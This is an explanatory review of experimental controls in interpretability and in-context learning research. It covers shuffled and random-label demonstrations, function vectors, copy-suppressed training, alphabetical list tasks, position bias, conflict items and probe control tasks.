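Todd and colleagues tested function vectors without demonstrations and with shuffled ones. Each score is an average over the same six tasks. GPT-NeoX is an open model with 20 billion parameters.

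| Model and added vector | No demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J, average residual stream | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 57.1% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

Shuffled demonstrations still show the template, the length of an answer and the kind of word it should be. In the prompt "France → Tokyo, Japan → Cairo, Egypt → Paris, Italy →", every output is a capital city and the correct capital of each example country appears somewhere, so "Rome" is a good guess for Italy.

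Shuffling probably hides even less in a capitalisation task, because a wrong pair such as "table → House" still has a capitalised output.

Shuffling can also leave some pairs correct by chance. If a researcher randomly shuffles ten different outputs, each has a one in ten chance of returning to its own input, so one pair stays correct on average. The probability that at least one does is about 63%. Rejecting such shuffles is easy and ensures that the control contains no correct pairs.

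Despite these leaks, the shuffled prompt is a useful test of whether a function vector does more than make the right kind of output more likely, such as capital cities in general. The shuffled demonstrations already provide that information, yet the function vector still adds 52 points in GPT-J, so it must carry something more specific.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors work simply by making certain output words more likely. They converted each vector into probabilities for output words. The capital-city vector's top words included "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the capitalisation vector's included capitalised words such as "Vanilla" and "Copy". They then built new vectors that produced the same probabilities for the top 100 words. Accuracy without demonstrations fell from 70.5% with the original vector to 5.7% with the new one for capitalisation, and from 83.2%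 to 58.1% for capital cities. The likely outputs therefore seem to account for more of the capital-city vector's effect than of the capitalisation vector's.

The choice of baseline can change how two methods compare. Adding the average residual stream brings GPT-J to 79.5% with shuffled demonstrations, not far below the function vector, but to only 9.5% without demonstrations. Reporting only the shuffled condition would make this cruder method look much better than it is on its own.

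As before, the scores cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten correct demonstrations, so with shuffled demonstrations it would probably score below 39.1% on the full dataset. Todd and colleagues compare results with and without this filter only for prompts that have no demonstrations.

### Do the correct pairs matter?

Min and colleagues found that correct labels in demonstrations often matter little. They gave models 16 demonstrations with either the correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's label set. (Probe controls also use random labels, but to train a probe.) Across 26 datasets, random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on the multiple-choice tasks.

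They concluded that the models mostly used abilities from their original training, and that the demonstrations helped by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible labels. This would explain why wrong labels do so little damage in sentiment analysis, where a model already associates praise with the word "positive".

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. They varied the percentage of correct labels, $s$, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy $y$:

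$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures sensitivity to the labels. It averaged about 0.31 over 17 classification datasets, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points on average. The slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

A random-label prompt understates the effect of the labels because some random labels are correct. With two equally likely labels, half of them are. At the average slope, changing the labels from all correct to half correct lowers the score by about 15 points, compared with 31 for making them all wrong.

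The steepest slope came from a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy dropped by about 80 points when all the labels were wrong. That leaves at most about 20%, so the wrong labels probably misled the model rather than forcing it to guess. It may have learned the reversed rule. But if one label is much more common than the other, reversing the labels also changes which one appears most often in the prompt, and the model may have favored the more frequent label. Min and colleagues found that random labels did less harm when they followed the true label frequencies, which is some evidence that frequencies matter. Shuffling outputs within a prompt avoids this problem because each output appears as often as before.

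The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Min and colleagues acknowledged that results vary by dataset, and GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news. They also averaged results from the direct method, which scores each label by its probability given the text, and the channel method, which scores each label by the probability of the text given that label. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method is less sensitive to wrong labels.

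Weak performance can also make labels look unimportant, because a model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. Yoo and colleagues found low sensitivity to labels mainly on tasks that the model could hardly do with correct labels. Min and colleagues noted that GPT-J, used directly, was no better than guessing on many of their classification datasets.

To compare tasks, Yoo and colleagues calculated how much of the gain from demonstrations depends on correct labels:

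$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{GT} - y_{RL}}{y_{GT} - y_{\varnothing}}$$

The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) compares a model's scores with correct labels ($y_{GT}$), random labels ($y_{RL}$) and no demonstrations ($y_{\varnothing}$). A value of 0 means that random labels work as well as correct ones, and 1 means that they work no better than giving no demonstrations.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for GPT-J on Todd and colleagues' six tasks. Accuracy with correct demonstrations should be close to 100% because of the filter. With shuffled outputs in place of random labels, the ratio is $(100 - 39.1)/(100 - 5.5) \approx 0.64$, so nearly two-thirds of the gain depends on the correct pairs, and the rest remains when the outputs are shuffled.

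That is a much larger share than in most of Min and colleagues' experiments, and it fits their warning that synthetic tasks with limited inputs may depend more on correct labels. A film review contains strong hints about its label, but a single word such as "clean" doesn't indicate whether the researcher wants its opposite, its French translation or its capitalised form.

### Separate heads for recognising and learning a task

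Pan and colleagues (2023) divided in-context learning into task recognition, which is working out the set of possible labels, and task learning, which is working out which inputs go with which labels. Random labels mostly disrupt task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads responsible for each part.

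Their method uses the vectors with which a model scores possible output tokens. Let $w_y$ be the vector for label $y$, and let $P$ project onto the space that all the label vectors span. For a head with output $a$ at the last token of the prompt, the two scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a^\top (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

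where $y^*$ is the correct label and the mean runs over the wrong ones. A head that makes "positive" and "negative" equally more likely can have a high recognition score, but its learning score is zero. A head gets a high learning score if it mainly widens the gap between the correct label and the others.

Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of heads of each kind on seven classification datasets, mostly using Llama 3 8B. They measured accuracy and how often the model answered with any of the labels in the demonstrations.

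- Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%.
- Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30.

Ablating the recognition heads limits accuracy to about 20%, because accuracy can't be higher than the share of valid answers. Guessing among the valid labels would give 40% on average. A researcher who measured only accuracy could mistake this low accuracy for the loss of everything the model knew about the task.

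The result for recognition heads follows partly from the method, which selects heads whose output points toward the label words, so removing them should make those words less likely. Two tests with altered demonstrations provide more independent evidence. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters in the demonstration texts, which left no rule to learn, ablating the learning heads had little effect, but ablating the recognition heads still greatly reduced performance.

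In the second test, Yang and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with arbitrary labels such as "0" and "1". Ablating the recognition heads then had little effect. They take this as support for their account, because the set of labels had changed. But a head that recognises label sets in general should still be useful when the labels are digits, so some of these heads may instead promote words related to the original labels. On the other hand, recognition heads were more consistent across datasets than learning heads and attended more to the labels in the demonstrations, which suggests a fairly general role.

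Yang and colleagues also used the outputs of each group of heads as a task vector. On classification prompts without demonstrations, vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy to the level that demonstrations give, while vectors from learning heads helped less. For writing a short positive or negative film review, vectors from learning heads worked better. They suggest this is because a review has no fixed set of possible answers.

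Word-pair tasks don't fit neatly into either category. Antonym and synonym tasks have largely the same output vocabulary, so recognising that vocabulary isn't enough to tell them apart. But the model only has to identify which familiar relation the demonstrations use; it doesn't have to learn from them that "dirty" is the opposite of "clean". Testing whether it can learn a new rule requires an arbitrary one, such as answering "7" for fruits and "3" for animals.

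Reporting the share of valid answers alongside accuracy also helps with word-pair suites. A model that answers "Madrid" for Italy after shuffled demonstrations has learned what kind of word to output but not which one, while a model that answers "pasta" has learned neither.

### Capitalisation in a model trained not to copy

Formatting-only tasks look simpler than uninformative prompts, because the relation is plain and a program can check the answers. For theirs, Todd and colleagues took ordinary words from a list ChatGPT supplied, and used the same words for capitalising and lowercasing. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that such tasks are not interchangeable.

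They wanted to know whether a model has to become good at copying before it can do abstractive tasks. Their training method, HAPAX, removes much of the reward for copying. Normally, a language model's training loss includes its error at every token. HAPAX leaves out any token that completes a pair of adjacent tokens seen earlier in the same text. If "green door" appears twice, the prediction of "door" after the second "green" doesn't count. Formally, for a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the excluded positions are

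$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

The repeated words stay in the text, so the model can still read them. It just gains nothing during training from predicting them.

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with one billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The HAPAX rule excluded 31.7% of those tokens from the loss. To check whether the lost training signal alone caused any difference, they trained a third model for 5,000 steps, excluding the same number of tokens at random. At 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, the third model 93.5%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The drop in copying therefore came from the choice of excluded tokens.

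The next table shows accuracy with five demonstrations, first for the ordinary model and then for the HAPAX model. For the middle column of results, Şahin and colleagues kept the correct answer to the query out of the demonstrations. The last column shows results for a larger pair of models, without that restriction.

| Task | Example | 1 billion parameters | Answer kept out | 2.8 billion parameters |
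|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the whole word | table → Table | 78.2 / 59.0% | 78.2 / 59.0% | 72.8 / 81.3% |
| Capitalise the first letter | table → T | 37.1 / 66.8% | 36.5 / 74.0% | 40.3 / 60.8% |
| Capitalise the second letter | table → A | 11.9 / 2.4% | 0.3 / 3.2% | 8.3 / 4.1% |
| Lowercase the first letter | Table → t | 71.1 / 66.5% | 72.4 / 76.8% | 55.0 / 74.2% |

In the smaller models, HAPAX training raised the score for capitalising the first letter by almost 30 points and lowered the score for capitalising the whole word by 19. A researcher who ran only one of these tasks could conclude that suppressing copying helps or hurts formatting, depending on the task.

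The task names are also misleading. Todd and colleagues describe the first-letter task as returning the whole word with its first letter capitalised, but the scores suggest that the answer is only the letter. Keeping the answer out of the demonstrations changes the first-letter scores, so many words in that task must share an answer. It has no effect when the answers are whole words, which are all different. Şahin and colleagues likewise report only 27 different answers for the second-letter task.

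Only the whole-word task tests written form alone. The others require the model to know how a word is spelled, even though the tokenizer may encode the whole word as a single token. The second-letter task also requires the model to find the right position.

The fall from 11.9% to 2.4% on the second letter says little about formatting at all. Four letters account for 59.7% of the answers, so the most common one must account for at least 14.9%. Both models scored below this majority baseline. A model that simply repeated a random letter from the demonstrations would be right at least 9% of the time. The ordinary model probably did something like that, because it fell to 0.3% when the demonstrations no longer contained the answer. The HAPAX model lost a lucky guess, not an ability. (Todd and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B couldn't beat the baseline on this task.)

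HAPAX's lower score on capitalising whole words is more interesting, because repeating a demonstration's output doesn't help there. Capitalising a word is close to copying it, so a model that copies poorly might do worse. But in the larger models the difference reversed, with HAPAX 8.5 points ahead. The main comparison at each size also uses one training run per method, and the published error bars cover only variation between test items. Of the three capitalisation results, only the gain on the first letter persists both in the larger models and when the answer is kept out.

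Even that gain depends on how strictly the method suppresses copying. A stricter version of HAPAX also excluded near-repetitions, such as the same word with and without a space before it, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Its accuracy was 24.0% on the first letter, below the ordinary model's, and 35.9% on whole words. If the stricter rule treats "table" and "Table" as near-repetitions, it may have removed some of the text from which a model learns capitalisation.

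### Copying and translation

Across all 34 abstractive tasks, the one-billion-parameter HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the demonstrations didn't contain the answer, HAPAX scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. Şahin and colleagues conclude that abstractive abilities can develop without strong copying.

Keeping the answer out of the demonstrations helps catch a model that copies, but it biases the comparison between these two models. In a sentiment task with two labels, all five demonstrations must then have the label that is wrong for the test review. A model that tends to repeat outputs will fail, while one that tends to avoid repetition will often pick the missing label, whether or not it understands the review. When Şahin and colleagues made this change, the larger HAPAX model's sentiment score rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. Some of its apparent advantage may therefore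 come from avoiding repetition.

Tasks whose answers never repeat are better evidence for the conclusion, because the change to the prompts doesn't affect them. At one billion parameters, HAPAX raised accuracy on past tenses from 55.3% to 78.2% and on plurals from 63.9% to 76.6%.

Translation scores also rose, though from a very low level. The test used 981 concepts in each of eight languages, always translating into English.

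| Source language | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| French | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| Portuguese | 4.7% | 8.1% |
| Chinese | 4.1% | 6.8% |
| Italian | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Japanese | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Polish | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The average rose from 4.3% to 6.1%, but only the gains for Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese were statistically significant. In the larger models, the average rose from 9.6% to 13.3%, with significant gains in seven of the eight languages.

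The low scores partly reflect strict marking. One example prompt pairs the French "argile" with "mud", although "clay" is the usual translation. The strict marking affects both models, so it matters less for the comparison. Any cognates with identical spelling would favour the ordinary model, which is better at copying, so they can't easily explain the gain. The results show that translation can survive weak copying, but the scores are too low to show that either model translates well.

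### Why one formatting task isn't enough

Function vectors show the same unevenness in GPT-J, a model with normal training. The vector for capitalising a word worked on 70.5% of queries without demonstrations, while the vector for lowercasing the first letter had hardly any effect. A researcher who used only the second task might conclude that function vectors can't represent formatting rules.

A sounder control would include at least one task that changes the whole word and one that returns a letter, with a baseline for each. The letter task needs particular care because a model that guesses only a few common letters can appear partly successful. If an ablation harms antonyms but neither formatting task, a problem with the template or with output in general is a much less likely explanation. If it harms only one formatting task, the difference may come from copying or spelling, and the researcher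 needs a further test before blaming the format.

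## Alphabetical-order and list-selection tasks

List-selection tasks have three or five words as their input, and the model has to return one of them by position (the first, middle or last), category (the only fruit among animals) or spelling (the first or last in alphabetical order). The prompts look alike under every rule, because each demonstration is a short list followed by one of its words. The same list can serve for all of them:

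| Rule | Answer for "wolf, pear, lion" |
|---|---|
| First word | wolf |
| Middle word | pear |
| Last word | lion |
| The fruit | pear |
| Alphabetically first | lion |
| Alphabetically last | wolf |

A model that has learned only to return some word from the list stays at chance under each rule. To do better, a model has to change its answer when the demonstrations change, even though the template, words and answer format stay the same.

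With three-word lists, the six rules have only three possible answers, so one solved list always fits more than one rule. In each three-word example that Park and colleagues give for the positional tasks, the answer also fits the matching alphabetical rule. The first word in "ostrich, since, out" is also alphabetically first, the last word in "salmon, rice, socks" is also alphabetically last, and the middle word in "garlic, candle, argue" is also in the middle alphabetically. More demonstrations make this overlap less likely. In a randomly ordered list of three, the alphabetically first word is also in first place a third of the time, so two demonstrations will both fit both rules one time in nine, while ten will all do so only about one time in 59,000.

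The category tasks have a different weakness. In each list, one word belongs to the target category and the rest belong to a single other category, so a model can pick the odd one out without identifying the target category. This shortcut solves both "find the adjective among verbs" and "find the verb among adjectives". In the concept-among-objects task, the answers include "whimsical" (with "radio" and "robot") and "read" (with "towel", "map", "hammock" and "blanket"), so picking the word that isn't a noun would also work.

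A swap experiment by Park and colleagues counts against the odd-one-out explanation, at least for one model. Their method records each attention head's average output on prompts with demonstrations, then learns how far to replace the head's normal output with that average when the prompt contains only a query. For the swap, they kept the averages from one task but used the heads selected for another. On lists of one adjective and two verbs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.1% with the heads selected for finding adjectives and 1.0% with those selected for finding verbs. If the heads promoted the odd one out, both sets should have worked. A model that picks a verb would get every list wrong.

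### Scores on the alphabetical tasks

Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J and Llama 2 13B on 27 extractive tasks. On a few of them, including choosing the alphabetically first word, neither model did better than chance, which was set at one divided by the list size. Todd and colleagues did not analyse those tasks further. Whether that was the right choice depends on why the models failed. Their summary list also leaves out the alphabetical tasks, but the 57-task version that Park and colleagues used includes them.

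Newer and larger models do little better from demonstrations. Each cell below shows the accuracy with ten demonstrations, then the accuracy with trained head weights and no demonstrations.

| Task | Chance | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of three words | 33% | 98.9 / 100.0% | 100.0 / 100.0% |
| Middle of three | 33% | 53.7 / 98.6% | 68.1 / 98.6% |
| Last of three | 33% | 97.0 / 100.0% | 94.8 / 100.0% |
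| Animal among two objects | 33% | 81.3 / 99.2% | 98.6 / 97.6% |
| Alphabetically first of three | 33% | 42.1 / 56.2% | 37.1 / 98.6% |
| Alphabetically last of three | 33% | 34.4 / 48.1% | 34.8 / 62.9% |
| Alphabetically first of five | 20% | 21.1 / 89.7% | 30.5 / 96.7% |
| Alphabetically last of five | 20% | 20.8 / 53.0% | 23.8 / 93.8% |

Given ten demonstrations, the study's 12 models, which range from 4 to 70 billion parameters, averaged 35% accuracy at picking the alphabetically first of three words and 24% at picking the first of five. For the alphabetically last word, they averaged 35% and 22%. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/210, which suggests a test set of 210 lists and a margin of error of about six points. The 70-billion-parameter model's 30.5% on five words is probably better than chance.

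The same models can return the first or last word almost perfectly in the positional tasks, so trouble reading a list in this template or copying a word from it is unlikely to explain their results on the other tasks. The middle word is harder, especially in lists of five, where the 12 models scored between 22% and 41% with demonstrations.

With trained head weights, however, the 70-billion-parameter model finds the alphabetically first of three words 98.6% of the time. The smaller Llama scores 89.7% on lists of five words but only 56.2% on lists of three, which should be easier. In the swap experiment, it scored 52.9% on three-word lists with the heads selected for the three-word task, but 86.7% with the heads selected for the five-word task. (The swap used only the heads with high weights, so its results differ a little from those in the table.) The model can therefore solve most three-word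 lists, but the training failed to find a good set of heads for them, and it is unclear why.

### What a model has to know about spelling

To find the alphabetically first word, a model has to recover at least the first letter of each word, compare the letters by their order in the alphabet, and return the right word. The first step is not trivial because the model's input doesn't include the spelling of each token, which the model has to learn from its training text.

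Park and colleagues included several tasks that test this knowledge more directly. The scores are in the same order as before.

| Task | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | deliver → D | 99.2 / 99.8% | 100.0 / 100.0% |
| Second letter | amazing → M | 32.1 / 97.4% | 37.6 / 98.2% |
| Last letter | clean → N | 20.9 / 94.0% | 35.1 / 97.7% |
| Letter after the first letter | microphone → N | 5.5 / 99.2% | 9.4 / 100.0% |

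The trained weights can hardly have taught Llama 3.1 8B to spell. The method adjusts only 1,024 numbers, one for each attention head, which is far too few to store the spellings of English words, and it is tested on words outside the training set. The model must have learned the later letters in its original training. Ten examples like "amazing → M" weren't enough to make it use them, so with demonstrations alone the models seem to have learned how words begin and not much else.

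The task in the last row of the table is the most relevant to alphabetical order because it requires the model to combine a word's first letter with knowledge of the alphabet. Both Llama models almost always fail with demonstrations and almost always succeed with trained weights. This suggests that they have what they need to compare words but don't infer from the demonstrations that the task requires it.

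The evidence is weaker for smaller models. The base version of Gemma 3 4B scored only 35.7% on the same task with trained weights, and 33.3% on choosing the alphabetically first of three words. These low scores could come from the model's limited ability or from the method, which has fewer weights to adjust because the model has 272 heads.

Later letters may also depend on different parts of the model. In the swap experiment, Llama 3.1 8B could return a word's first letter using heads selected for capitalising the whole word. To return the last letter in capitals, it needed heads from one of the two last-letter tasks, which gave 86.0% and 87.7%, compared with 42.7% for the next best task. A model that compares first letters well could therefore have trouble with words that start with the same letter.

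Errors on a yes-or-no question, such as whether "ice" comes before "house", may reflect a general lean towards yes or no, even in a model that knows the alphabet. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separates supporting a value statement from opposing it. This direction almost perfectly matched the one separating true from false claims about letter order. When they pushed the activations against the correct answer, the model made more mistakes and wrote reasoning to support them. In one case, it claimed that "i" comes before "h" to justify putting "ice" before "house". Asking the model to select from a list avoids this problem, but the model may prefer certain positions in the list.

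### How much a crude strategy can score

A high score on an alphabetical task can also be misleading, because most lists require very little spelling knowledge. Suppose a list has three words whose first letters are independent and uniformly random. The first letter alone settles which word comes first unless two or more words tie for the earliest letter. If $j$ letters of the alphabet come after the winning letter, the other two words must both start with one of those $j$ letters. Any of the three words can be the winner, so the probability is

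$$\frac{3}{26^3}\sum_{j=0}^{25} j^2 = \frac{3 \times 5525}{17576} \approx 0.943$$

The first letter alone determines the answer in about 94% of lists. A model that uses only the first letter and guesses between tied words scores about 97% overall. For lists of five words, the first letter is enough in about 91% of cases, and the same strategy scores about 95%.

Now suppose a model knows even less and can tell only whether a word's first letter is in the first half of the alphabet (A to M) or the second. It picks at random among the words from the first half, or among all three if there are none. Ignoring ties, the possible cases are:

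| Words starting with A to M | Probability | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 |

The expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{3}{8}\cdot 1 + \frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{31}{48} \approx 0.65$$

With three words to choose from, a model that can tell which half of the alphabet a letter is in, but can't order letters within a half, scores nearly double the chance level of one third. With five words, the same model scores about 47%, against a chance level of 20%.

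With demonstrations, the models averaged about 35% on three words, far below the 65% they would get by knowing only which half of the alphabet each letter is in. Since they can name first letters almost perfectly, it seems more likely that they failed to infer the rule than that they inferred it and compared letters badly. Llama 3.1 8B with trained weights scored 56.2%, which is also below 65%, so that score alone is not evidence that the model can order letters. Its 89.7% on five words is much stronger evidence, because knowing only the half of the alphabet would give about 47%.

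The 70-billion-parameter model's scores of 98.6% and 96.7% are within the margin of error of those expected from comparing first letters alone (97% and 95%), so they don't show that the model ever compares second letters. With uniformly random first letters, only about 12 of 210 three-word lists would require that comparison. Real word lists probably have more ties on the first letter, because far more English words begin with "s" or "c" than with "x" or "z", so a researcher should count the ties in the dataset.

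Alphabetical-order tasks can vary how many initial letters the words in a list share. One group of lists could have first letters far apart in the alphabet, another could have neighbouring first letters, and others could have words that share one or more initial letters, as in "plate, planet, plaster". Reporting results for each group separately shows at what point a model can no longer compare the words correctly.

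### Position bias

Without demonstrations, the score on each list task depends on which item the model returns by default. The LLaMA models that Hendel and colleagues tested tended to repeat the start of the list. Llama 3.1 70B returned the first word of 81.9% of three-word lists, the middle word of 0.5% and the last word of 0.0%. If answers are equally common in all positions, these rates alone should give a score of about 27% on an alphabetical task. Park and colleagues found scores of 30.0% for the alphabetically first word and 23.3% for the last, an average of about 27%.

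In lists of five, the answer seems to come first more often in one alphabetical task than in the other. The next table gives scores without demonstrations for three base models. Its last column estimates how often the answer comes first, assuming the models are right only when they return the first word.

| Model | Returns first word | Alphabetically first / last | Estimated share of answers in first place |
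|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.9% | 22.9 / 11.9% | 28 / 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.8% | 20.5 / 11.0% | 28 / 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.6% | 22.4 / 12.9% | 25 / 15% |

The estimates are similar across the models, which suggests that the lists themselves are the cause, though a shared preference for words early in the alphabet could produce the same pattern. An imbalance in the answer's position could raise a model's score on one task by several points even if the model doesn't know the alphabet. Putting the answer in every position equally often would prevent this.

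The default choice also depends on the template. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over the 28 extractive tasks without demonstrations was 5.0% with an arrow between input and output and 26.9% with "question:" before the input. With ten demonstrations, the average was between 77% and 79% for all five templates tested.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, measured position bias by having Google's Gemma 4-e4b read two short documents that recommended different words. For example, an older guideline recommending "Agile" might be followed by a newer team update recommending "Waterfall". If the model chooses "Waterfall", it may prefer newer sources, the second document or that word. Swapping only the order of the documents doesn't separate a preference for the word from a preference for newer sources, so Fitch also swapped which document recommended which word, giving four versions of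 each item.

Let $e_1$ to $e_4$ be the model's log-odds for "Waterfall" over "Agile" in the four versions, with "Waterfall" in the second document in versions 1 and 4. The preferences for the word and for the second position are

$$\text{word} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4}{4}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + e_4}{4}$$

Each word appears equally often in each position and each kind of source, so a preference for one of these doesn't affect the estimates of the others. The position effect was negative in all ten sets of wording, meaning that the model favoured the first document. It ranged from −0.17 to −0.88, or odds of 1.2 to 1 up to 2.4 to 1 when no other preference applies. The study covers one model and 13 word pairs, and the bias in plain word lists may be larger or smaller. But because wording alone changed the effect fivefold, a figure from one template is a poor basis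 for correcting position bias in another.

For word lists, a similar design would show the same three words in all six orders. A model that always takes the first word will choose each word twice, while one that follows an alphabetical rule will choose the same word every time. A model with a fixed preference for one word will also choose the same word every time, so the researcher needs to run the same lists with the opposite rule, which changes the correct answer but not the preferred word.

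The internal encodings of small networks give some support to the idea that alphabetical order shouldn't depend on list order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to copy or rearrange lists of up to six letters, then tried to replace each network's encoding of a list with a simple formula. A formula that ignored the letters' positions worked badly for copying and reversing. It worked well for networks that learned to sort letters alphabetically, which makes sense because the original order doesn't affect the sorted list. However, a large language model also has to find the winning word in the prompt and copy it, so it may well keep track of positions even when it follows an alphabetical rule.

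### Items on which the shortcut and the rule disagree

If a shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer, a correct response is no evidence for either over the other. Conflict items avoid this by making them give different answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a whole task this way, using made-up words and endings. A prompt first defines four endings:

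> small dap = dap-il, big trum = trum-or, one fen = fen-um, many pab = pab-nak

It then demonstrates three of the four possible combinations and asks for the missing one:

> small one gib = gib-il-um, small many vok = vok-il-nak, big one zud = zud-or-um, big many wug =

Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". The closest demonstration is "big one zud", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um". The words, endings and definitions change with every prompt, so a model can't rely on a fixed association.

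Yang, Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities of the rule-based answer, $p_r$, and the copied answer, $p_c$:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}$$

Of 17 models, six favoured copying (a value of at least 0.70), eight favoured the rule (at most 0.30), and three fell in between. Size didn't determine the result, since Pythia 12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B followed the rule.

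The ratio ignores every answer except the rule-based and copied ones. If a model gives the rule-based answer a probability of 0.003 and the copied one 0.001, $P(\text{copy})$ is 0.25, and the model appears to favour the rule even though it would almost never write either answer. The study therefore also measured accuracy among all four combinations of endings and whether a model could write the answer without being given any options. Models that favoured the rule generally did better on both measures.

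To test whether the closest demonstration caused the copying, the researchers removed it, which weakened the copied answer, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect. They also blocked the models from reading particular tokens when producing an answer. Blocking the conflicting ending ("-um") changed the balance between the two answers most in models that copied, while blocking the requested value ("many") had the larger effect in models that followed the rule.

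Conflict items can also reveal a change before it shows up in accuracy. In training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, the requested value began to matter more than the conflicting ending somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but accuracy among the four combinations didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The same approach works for word lists. In each of these examples, the task is to find the alphabetically first word:

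| Shortcut | List | Shortcut's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first word | wolf, bear, lion | wolf | bear |
| Take the shortest word | butterfly, cow, horse | cow | butterfly |
| Take a common word | house, water, abacus | house or water | abacus |
| Repeat an answer from a demonstration, here "lion" | lion, tiger, goat | lion | goat |
| Take any word starting with A to M | bear, lion, goat | any of the three | bear |
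| Compare only first letters | plate, planet, plaster | any of the three | planet |

Word length and frequency are often easier to control by matching the words in each list on both, so that a model can't use either to pick the answer. If matching leaves too few words, the researcher can calculate what "always take the shortest word" and "always take the most common word" would score on the finished dataset. Both scores should be close to one over the list size.

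The results for conflict items belong in a separate column. Suppose a model has to pick the alphabetically first of three words, and that word is listed first in a third of the lists. An overall accuracy of 67% could mean that the model gets 67% right wherever the answer is listed. It could also mean that the model gets 100% right when the answer is listed first and 50% right otherwise, which suggests that it often just picks the first word listed.

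A dataset of only conflict items would create a new shortcut. If the correct answer is never the first word, a model can learn from the demonstrations to avoid that position and reach 50% accuracy by guessing between the other two words. Including lists where the first word is correct, in both the demonstrations and the queries, prevents this.

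## Controls for probes and interventions

Conflict items show which rule a model's answers follow, but not where in the model the rule is. Researchers use probes and ablations to find out, and each method needs its own controls.

### Random labels for a probe

A probe for parts of speech can score well just by memorising that "the" is a determiner and "house" is a noun, because a model's activations also encode the identity of each word.

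Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise words in this way. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and about 40,000 training sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech labels. Their control has four steps:

1. Give each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random, drawing common labels more often, as in the real task.
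2. Use that label wherever the word appears, in both the training and the evaluation sentences.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, which gives each word a random label. Nothing about English connects "house" to its random label, so the probe can learn it only by recognising the word and remembering the label.

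| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are only 0.1 points apart on the real labels, but the larger one is 21.6 points ahead on random labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way of restraining probes at the time, slightly lowered the larger probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

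A probe that could have memorised the labels may still have read them from the activations, so selectivity doesn't show how much of a score came from memorising. The linear probe's selectivity of 26.0, for example, doesn't mean that the other 71.2 points came from memorising.

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 versus 31.4). Words are easier to identify in the first layer, so the probe may have relied more on word identity there.

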